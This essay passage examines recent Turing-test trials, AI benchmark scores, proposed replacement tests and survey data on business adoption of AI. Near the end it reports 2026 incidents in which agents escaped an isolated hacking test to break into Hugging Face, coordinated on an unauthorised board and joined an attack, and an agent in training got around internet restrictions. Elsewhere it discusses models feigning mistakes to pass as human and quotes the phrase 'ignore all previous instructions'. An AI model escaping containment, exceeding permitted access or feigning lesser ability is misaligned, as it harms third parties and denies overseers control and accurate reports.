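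Imitating a particular person for an audience of his friends should be harder. Wellyanto and colleagues tried this with a system based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it a personality profile, a 2,400-word autobiography of the lead author and access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations.

The experiment began with a human baseline. In groups of three friends, one tried to imitate another while the third questioned them both. The interrogator identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. The system then imitated the author in games with 20 of his friends. Interrogators took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed against a friend who was also imitating him, but they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds when it competed against the author himself.

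Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the samples are too small for this to mean much. Even if the system had beaten the author in only 6 of 20 rounds, that wouldn't have been significantly below chance. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to play two games at once. The interrogators didn't know that any player was a machine, so this wasn't strictly a Turing test. When asked at the end whether a player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

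The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They noticed that the system exaggerated the author's style, using too many emojis and the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't object, and he thought the real author would have. Another recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had seen the same exchange but did not use it.

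### Other tasks and other judges

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports a much larger set of tests, with 72,191 judgements by 1,916 people and ten AI judges. It compares 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks (describing an image, associating words and conversing) and three vision tasks (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people will look). It concludes that current systems are "approaching" the ability to pass as human, which is a weaker claim than Jones and Bergen's. Word association is especially relevant because Robert French expected machines without human experience to give themselves away by their associations. But most of these tasks don't let the judge ask a follow-up question, so the results show how wide a range of human behaviour machines can copy but little about how well they would do against a determined interrogator.

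Chatbots rarely recognised machines in a trial at Université Paris Cité described by Inc. Russia. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each asked hidden players up to ten questions. The players were 20 volunteers and the same seven models, which played once with a brief instruction to act human and once as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typing errors. The chatbots detected a machine in only three of 98 attempts, and never when it had the detailed persona. In those three cases, the answers were too neat and well organised.

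On average, the chatbots called machines human more often than they called real people human, so a tendency to call everyone human doesn't fully explain the low figure. They made the same mistake as the interrogators who preferred GPT-4.5 to a person. A chatbot of this generation wouldn't be much use for filtering out fake accounts.

### The case that machines haven't passed yet

One reader of *large language models pass the turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2025 preprint, thought it was too soon to say that AI had passed. People who take this view usually object that the trials used lay judges and short games, and that nobody had much to gain by being right. The students played for course credit and the Finnish judges for a chance at a gift card. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest tests of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy,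 and practice rounds in which interrogators learn whether they were right.

The most convincing complaint is that the games were short. Each witness answered only four to eleven questions, and much of what a person can do in conversation, such as remembering an earlier remark or changing her mind for a reason, doesn't come up in four questions.

The complaint about lay judges is harder to assess. Players who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest, but few of them can have been experts in exposing one. An expert would probably start with the jailbreaks and strange messages that most interrogators never tried. This may not be a fair test, though. Proudfoot reads Turing as ruling out trick questions, and a model that follows "ignore all previous instructions" has a flaw in its defences but may still be able to hold a human conversation. Developers might also be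 able to fix such flaws fairly easily.

Paying interrogators for accuracy might make less difference. Wellyanto and colleagues ran all-human games in which interrogators tried to recognise a friend and were paid only when they were right. The interrogators were still wrong in 13 of 30 rounds. But recognising a friend is a different task from recognising a machine, and nobody has run the same Turing test with and without rewards.

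Elaph quotes Jones as saying it is hard to argue that the models haven't passed when interrogators choose them as the human significantly more often than they choose actual people. He is right about the test he ran. Anyone who said before 2025 that no machine could win a five-minute three-party game was wrong, and shouldn't now claim to have meant a two-hour one. But some people specified a longer test well in advance, and they can reasonably wait for that test.

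Pantsar proposes a different test, in which researchers would put an AI system into an existing online community, such as one for mathematicians, without telling its members, and question them after some time. This would test whether the machine can do what the community values, over weeks if necessary. It would also be a secret experiment, like the one that angered users of r/ChangeMyView.

### The bet on 2029

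Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor agreed on their longer test in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass it by the end of 2029 and Kapor bet that none would. Each staked $10,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules on Kurzweil's website, the test works as follows:

1. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
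2. All four candidates try to seem as human as possible, and any of them may invent a life story.
3. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

The computer has to meet both conditions. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain nearly ninety questions, and perhaps many more, since the judge has only one partner to question. Even a flawless imitation could easily fail the ranking condition by bad luck, because it would be as likely as any of the people to rank near the bottom and there are only three judges.

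In 1952 Turing guessed that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass a long test, which would mean the 2050s or later. Kapor thought a machine couldn't learn enough from text to pass one, because so much human knowledge comes from having a body and living a life. The evidence for Kapor's view is mixed. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a model in the five-minute games, which counts against him. But in Finland, judges who looked for signs of a personal life did slightly better than chance, and climbers noticed something wrong when a model talked about fear.

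Kurzweil's date looks more plausible now than it did before 2025, because until then no machine had won even a five-minute three-party test. The models in these trials are also no longer the best available, and developers could train a newer one specifically to sound human. But going from eleven questions to ninety may be a large step. The friends who questioned the imitation of Wellyanto's lead author noticed its repeated greetings and stock emojis within ten minutes. A judge with two hours would have much longer to notice such habits and ask about them.

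## What the models that passed could and could not do

In early 2025, GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation, but it solved only about 10% of a set of puzzles on which ordinary people averaged 64%. Newer models have closed most of this gap, but their scores don't support the claim that passing the Turing test shows general intelligence, because that claim is about the models that passed, as they were at the time.

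### GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in early 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest and most knowledgeable model. Its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), distinguishes two ways of improving a language model. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 in the first way, by training a larger model on more text, which mainly improves a model's knowledge. The second way is to train a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers, which produces a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 or o3-mini.

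GPT-4.5's strengths suited a conversation test. It correctly answered 78% of a set of questions about people, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's own testers found it warm and natural to talk to. It was also better than GPT-4o at keeping to its instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them, and a model needs a similar ability to stay in character under questioning. In one test, each model played a maths tutor who must not reveal the answer, even when the user tried to trick it. GPT-4.5 kept the answer secret 77% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1.

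GPT-4.5 did badly on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the non-profit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025) reported in March that GPT-4.5 had solved 10.3% of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and none of the harder ARC-AGI-2. People averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within the two attempts allowed.

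Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles use a shape as a symbol, and even reasoning models looked for symmetry in the shape instead of working out what it stood for. Other puzzles combine several rules that affect one another, or have a rule that changes with the context. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles rely only on basic concepts that children usually acquire before the age of four.

These results are the strongest evidence that GPT-4.5 lacked general intelligence, because ordinary people do well on the puzzles without special training. Part of the gap probably arises because a language model receives the grids as rows of numbers, a format in which people would also do worse. But the format can't explain all of it, because o3-mini had the same disadvantage and solved 35% of ARC-AGI-1.

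OpenAI also gave GPT-4.5 more than 100 hacking challenges, which typically require breaking into flawed software to retrieve hidden text. With twelve attempts at each, the model completed 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones. Most adults couldn't complete even the high-school challenges, so these failures matter less when comparing the model with people.

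METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-4.5 had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate is rough because METR had an earlier version of the model for just a week and ran it with software designed for o1. Many people couldn't do these technical tasks without training, but a programmer who failed at half of all half-hour jobs would be of limited use, and real projects take much longer.

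ARC Prize's results from March 2025 don't include LLaMa-3.1-405B. The best way to compare it with GPT-4.5 is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale. The differences between scores mean more than any single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 and LLaMa 128. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126, which is close enough to LLaMa's score, given the margins of error, that LLaMa may not have been more capable. So anyone who takes LLaMa's pass as proof of general intelligence should probably say that GPT-4 already had it in 2023.

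### How far later models have come

Several reasoning models were already ahead of GPT-4.5 when it came out. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142 and o3-mini 141, though o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 is within the margin of error. The difference is clearer on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where o3-mini solved more than three times as many as GPT-4.5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 53% for o3, which came out in April.

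ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to show which of these models was better. o3 and o3-mini scored at most 3% on it, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) does not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a model can get them through chance patterns. GPT-4.5's score of zero therefore shows that it was far behind people, but not that it was behind the reasoning models.

Models improved quickly after that. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2 when it ran inside a system built by the company Poetiq, which measured the score itself. In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI puts Astra at 167 on its index. For long tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*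 (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest METR can measure reliably with its current tasks.

| Measure | GPT-4.5 | Later model | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10% | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 75% (GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's system) | 60% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 137 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | No score |
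| METR time horizon | About 30 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | No score |

Astra scores 30 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index, more than two and a half times the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. LLaMa passed the five-minute test with an even lower score. Most of the improvement since 2023 has therefore been above a level that was already enough to pass. If the test marks a threshold, it is low compared with what models can do now.

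Part of the improvement may be specific to the tests. One observer told Poetiq that its method was tailored to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other problems. Developers can also prepare for a well-known type of puzzle even when they can't see the exact questions. Combining many tests into an index reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

ARC Prize tried to stay ahead of the models with ARC-AGI-3, which requires them to solve game-like tasks by trial and error, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. At first even the best models failed almost completely. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed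 by OpenAI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So the result of an ability test can depend heavily on the set-up around the model, much as GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test depended on its persona prompt.

### Whether better models win more often

ELIZA and older language models did poorly in three-party tests, so doing well in one takes some ability. But among recent models, the more capable one often doesn't have the higher win rate.

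The persona prompt provides the simplest evidence that the win rate does not measure intelligence. This page of advice about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model. A prompt can bring out abilities that a model already has, but this one is unlikely to help with the puzzles or the half-hour programming tasks.

With the plain prompt, LLaMa did about as well as GPT-4.5, although it was nine points behind on Epoch AI's index. Its win rate was much higher than GPT-4o's (38% against 21%), although their index scores were nearly the same. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a much higher win rate than LLaMa, as its greater ability would suggest. The order of the models depended as much on the prompt as on their ability.

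GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, 13 points above GPT-4.5, but won only 59% of its games. Its games were longer than GPT-4.5's, and it faced only players from Prolific, while GPT-4.5 also faced students, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at imitation.

Comparing GPT-5 with LLaMa is fairer, since both played in the fifteen-minute trial with the same prompt and the same kind of opponents. GPT-5 scored 22 points higher on the index, but its win rate was only about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 150 games each, GPT-5's true advantage might be as large as 15 percentage points, or LLaMa might be slightly better. If general ability strongly affected win rates at this level, a 22-point gap on the index should have produced a clearer result.

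Even a perfect imitation would win only half its games, so there is no obvious reason why a model that already wins more than half would win more as it becomes more capable. GPT-5's 59% is closer to 50% than GPT-4.5's 73%, though this may be a coincidence. The main trials didn't include o1 or o3-mini, so we can't tell from them whether the reasoning models of early 2025 would have done better or worse than GPT-4.5.

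### Hiding ability and showing it

Imitating a person and doing useful work often require opposite behaviour. A client who asks for a summary of Mongolian tax law wants an accurate answer as soon as possible. An interrogator who gets one in three seconds knows that it came from a machine, so a model trying to pass should plead ignorance, or answer slowly and make a mistake. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge.

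A very capable model can therefore fail the test by showing more ability than a person would. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt probably lost some games for this reason, because it wrote like an assistant, and few people give complete, well-organised answers when chatting with a stranger.

A model with serious weaknesses can also pass, because ignorance makes it seem more human. If an interrogator sets a hard puzzle and the witness types "no idea", the witness could be a person who finds the puzzle hard, a machine that can't solve it, or a machine pretending it can't. To learn anything from a failure, the interrogator has to set a task that nearly everyone can do.

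The trials' format made it difficult for interrogators to set GPT-4.5 the kinds of task it was known to fail. Messages were limited to 300 characters, but a single ARC grid with 20 rows and 20 columns has 400 squares, and the interrogator would also have to type the examples. Games lasted only five minutes, which ruled out half-hour tasks.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test has changed because computers have improved. In 1950, intelligence probably seemed the greatest obstacle to appearing human, so Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Computers are now so good at logic and arithmetic that skill in them no longer suggests that the speaker is human, and interrogators look for personality and humour instead. Jones and Bergen conclude that passing should count as only one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

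Seeming human does take real ability. GPT-4.5 had to follow two or three threads of conversation, judge what a shy teenager would know, and respond to jokes and odd questions from strangers. ELIZA can do none of this, and a program that could would have seemed remarkable in 2015. But the results on puzzles and longer tasks show that GPT-4.5 lacked many other abilities.

### Bringing the two together

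Defenders of the Turing test can reply that all this is a problem with short, casual games, not with Turing's idea. Judges with several hours and no limit on message length could paste in a puzzle, teach the witness an invented language and ask for a translation, or ask it to find the bug in a long program. Such a test would expose a machine that couldn't do what people can do, so passing would again be good evidence of ability.

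This reply fits well with ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under that definition, we will have achieved AGI when we can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A determined interrogator looks for such a task, because the human witness can do it and the machine can't. If the best interrogators kept failing to find one, that would be strong evidence that few were left, at least among tasks that people can do by text. In early 2025, by contrast, a small enough ARC-style puzzle might well have exposed GPT-4.5.

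A harder test would catch a machine that is worse than people, but it would still penalise one that is better. People get about a third of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles wrong, so Astra would have to slow down and make mistakes on purpose to pass. Judges who want to know what a machine can do would learn more if it didn't have to pretend to be human. Two well-known proposals remove that requirement and ask the machine to do real work.

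### Suleyman's test of making $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) describes a test in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. The system must think of an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and put it on sale. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the original test reveals nothing about what a system understands or whether it can plan far ahead. His test would measure whether a system can set goals and carry out a complicated plan, which a five-minute chat does not measure.

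The test is too hard, though, to be a test of human-level intelligence. Most intelligent people given $100,000 would not turn it into $1 million, so a machine's failure would show very little. The test needs a comparison group of people with the same money and time, just as Turing compared his machine with a man.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because it depends partly on luck. Someone who gambled the $100,000 at fair odds would have a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million. If ten people tried this, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%. Suleyman's rules require a product rather than a bet, but an ordinary product can also become popular by chance. A single success that a company chose to publicise would therefore be much weaker evidence than a good average over many attempts.

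Suleyman expected a system to pass within two years, by about June 2025, which was probably too optimistic. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of only a few hours, and launching a product takes months. Shin's article describes the test as a proposal and reports no trial. Suleyman thought a system that passed would have "seismic" consequences for the world economy. That makes sense if the system could pass repeatedly, but less so if it succeeded once by luck.

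### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a more careful test in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject doesn't know about in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

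Ng keeps the judge's freedom to ask for anything, which he considers the best feature of Turing's test. Most tests of AI have a fixed set of questions, and he thinks developers end up adjusting their models to those questions, at least indirectly. They can't do this for a job the judge hasn't invented yet. He drops the imitation because it rewards the wrong things. In the Loebner contests, he says, a program needed to simulate typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps even more than it needed to show intelligence.

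The training period makes the test more demanding. A model might already know a great deal about call centres, but it would also have to learn this company's procedures and apply on Wednesday a correction it received on Monday. This would test the ability to adapt, which some critics consider essential to general intelligence, more directly than conversation does. The test would still not cover physical work, since Ng has in mind a remote worker without a webcam.

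The main weakness of Ng's test is that one judge's choice of job could decide the result. A machine that succeeds in a call centre may fail as a bookkeeper, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs it must do. A judge who knew the machine's weaknesses could also choose a job it was bound to fail. To show general intelligence, the test would need many judges and a wide range of jobs, with skilled people doing the same jobs for comparison. That would cost far more than giving students course credit for a few short chats.

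Ng announced the test without results. He wrote that it would be good if every system failed a first competition, because this would correct exaggerated claims that AGI is close. He wanted this partly because he had seen such claims mislead students, some of whom were avoiding whole fields of study, and chief executives deciding what to invest in.

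## Whether social and economic transformation followed

Language models first passed a controlled three-party Turing test in March 2025. By late 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI and AI developers' sales had multiplied, but most firms still reported no effect on their staff or productivity. These changes are far smaller than those of the industrial revolution. The fastest changes came in programming, AI research and hacking, none of which requires a machine to pass as a person.

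### How people reacted

OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" and that "not much about the world changed". The company found this a little strange because people had talked about the milestone for decades.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the same remark before any machine had passed a controlled three-party test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, replied that humans were still ahead in the data. He was right about the trial he cited, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, in which ELIZA had even beaten GPT-3.5. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman traced the first sign of what he called the "spiritual Turing test" to GPT-3, a 2020 model. He seems to have meant a gradual change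 in how chatbots struck people, with no exact date. By 2025 many people had been chatting with ChatGPT for over two years, so a trial showing that models can sound human probably did little to change what they believed.

The pass did attract attention, and Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* remarks on the "sheer amount of publicity". When the magazine asked Cameron Jones what the result meant, he laughed and said he was still struggling with that question. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* covered the published paper in 2026 and called the development concerning, mainly because of the risk of counterfeit people.

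In a 2024 *Science* essay, *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had suggested a reason for the calm. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and they changed their minds when computers without it played well. They may now be changing their minds about fluent conversation too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes a similar point in its title, and describes a contract for which the definition matters. Under an agreement of October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify any claim that it has. GPT-4.5 had won its games seven months earlier, but the two companies evidently didn't think this settled whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

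Kurzweil had expected a muted reception in any case. Whether transformation followed is a question about what people and firms did.

### How many firms use AI

The most useful regular count comes from the U.S. Census Bureau. The Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

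The Bureau has changed its question twice since the pass. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that the share answering yes had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68%, which implies a share of a little under 10%. The Bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails, and the share jumped to about 18%. A graph that joined the two series would show adoption almost doubling in a few weeks only because the question changed.

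On the broader question, AI use rose fairly steadily, from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it explains was formerly called AI. The first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

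Large firms are more likely to use AI. Among those with at least 250 employees, Willison shows the share rising from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. AI use also varies by industry. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Because large firms employ so many people, the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

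At about that time, some observers thought adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy", partly because answers to the old Census question showed use falling at the largest firms. Growth since then suggests this was a short pause. Firms have also adopted AI roughly as they planned. TechInformed describes a study by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20% of firms said in late 2025 that they expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Gradual, planned growth is typical of a useful new technology.

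Many of these firms use AI only lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business. A firm can answer yes to the Census question whether it has rebuilt itself around AI agents or an employee has just asked a chatbot to improve a brochure.

### What has changed inside firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

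Two American surveys had similar findings about jobs. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that AI had not changed total employment over six months at about 96% of the firms using it in a Census supplement. The rest were evenly split between increases and decreases. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme.

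| Survey | Who answered | Firms using AI | No effect on staff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | A representative sample of American businesses | 25% in autumn 2026 | 96% of users, in a supplement around the end of 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 69% | About 90% of executives, over three years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 graduates of its own programme | 86% | 84% of users |

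The surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI, mainly because they asked different firms different questions. Owners who signed up for a Goldman Sachs course, for example, are not typical. But in every sample, at least five firms in six reported no effect on staff numbers.

Effects on profit are more common, but they aren't spreading. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 39% of respondents reported that AI had some effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 37%, a difference too small to mean much. Over the same year, the share of large organisations putting AI agents into wide use rose from 27% to 40%. Companies were therefore deploying much more capable systems without becoming more likely to report an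 effect on profit.

"Some effect" is also a low bar. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* says that only about 6% of respondents in the 2025 survey attributed at least 5% of their earnings to AI. Agents also remain uncommon in any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, on the 2026 survey of 1,719 people, gives 12% for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

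Programming shows how a large gain in one task can bring customers a much smaller one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. As a simplified example, suppose a release takes a team 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can make 30% more releases. Further improvements in coding will help less and less, because the other 64 hours are spent deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. Downloads need not rise with releases, since people don't have 30% more time to try new apps.

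These findings are good evidence that no transformation had happened by 2026, but weaker evidence that none has started. Economic historians think that British output per person grew by less than 1% a year in the early decades of the industrial revolution, so a survey of factory owners in 1780 might well have found little change. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years than it had so far, raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cutting employment by 0.7%. These effects would be noticeable for such a short period, but most people would still have the same jobs at the end of it.

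### Where change has been fast

AI companies have grown very quickly. Sherwood News gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, a rival, had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the figures are uncertain. If they are right, the two companies' combined revenue was about $135 billion a year. Some months earlier, Mint had put the revenue of all AI services at about $50 billion.

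Sales of $135 billion are still only about a thousandth of the world's output. Mint also cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI would need to bring in about $650 billion a year to justify what technology firms plan to spend on it by 2030. The spending is already having a large effect on construction and the chip industry. The Next Web reported that five large technology companies were on course to invest more than $650 billion in 2026, or about 2% of American output. But these companies are betting that AI will transform the economy. Investors also spent heavily on railways and fibre-optic cable, and many lost money even though both proved useful.

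The most worrying evidence about jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" research at Stanford University, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

This can be reconciled with the surveys of firms. A company that stops hiring graduates but keeps everyone else may see little change in its total headcount for a year or two. Most American firms also have only a few employees and rarely hire graduates, so a few thousand large companies could account for most of the gap without changing the 96% figure much. AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and a hiring boom in software ended in the same years. But the gap is substantial, and it appears in the kind of job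 where we would expect to see an effect of AI first.

The boldest claims are about AI research itself. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from a company that sells Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of code is also a limited measure of Claude's contribution, because writing code is only part of the work.

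OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

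Even so, AI's share of AI research may matter more than the economic figures. Kurzweil's argument requires machines to become better than people soon after matching them, and the most direct way for that to happen is for machines to do AI research. If the 26% figure is roughly right and keeps growing, the slow progress of AI in shops and factories may be a poor guide to the next ten years.

AI systems also caused serious security incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported in an independent study that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its own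 safety rules. Later that month, it paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

In July, Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) reported that Altman believed the singularity had begun. Eight months earlier, his company had written that it expected daily life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant". When the article appeared, about one in five American firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. One can believe that AI research has reached a turning point and that most people haven't yet felt it, but calling this a singularity uses the word very loosely.

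### What forecasters expected after a pass

*How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is about how soon general AI will follow the passing of the test. "Silver" refers to the medal Hugh Loebner offered for passing a text-only test. The 41 people who answered gave a median of 1.3 years. A version from October 2025, shown beside Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), gives a range of about 1.1 to 2.8 years.

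If the March 2025 trial counts as a pass, the forecast implies that AGI would arrive in July 2026, with a range from April 2026 to January 2028. Only 41 people contributed, and some may not have revisited the question, which opened in 2020. Still, these forecasters took the herald claim seriously, since they expected the test to be passed shortly before general AI arrived, not decades before.

Part of this closeness may come from how AGI is defined. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5%, who may consult experts. Under that definition, there is no gap between passing the test and the arrival of AGI, whatever happens to the economy. The Decoder describes a Metaculus question in which passing a two-hour adversarial test is one of several requirements an AI must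 meet to count as general.

If passing the Turing test is one of several requirements for AGI, AGI cannot arrive before a machine passes. A short forecast interval between the two then means that forecasters expect conversation to be among the last requirements machines meet, which was natural to expect in 2020. But GPT-4.5 passed a short version of the test while failing almost every ARC-AGI puzzle, so machines met at least that version of the requirement earlier in the sequence than forecasters expected.

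Later forecasts suggest that most people on Metaculus either don't count the March 2025 pass as the start of the predicted wait or now expect a longer one. In July 2026, the site's forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, nearly three and a half years after that first controlled pass. The October 2025 estimate for passing the long adversarial test was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Someone who thinks only the long test signals general AI can therefore say that the prediction's deadline hasn't arrived.

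None of these questions is about the economy. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* wanted forecasts of economic growth instead, which anyone could check year by year. The commenter reasoned that AI could transform the economy while small giveaways still marked it as a machine, or could pass an adversarial test and change little.

### Whether passing heralded these changes

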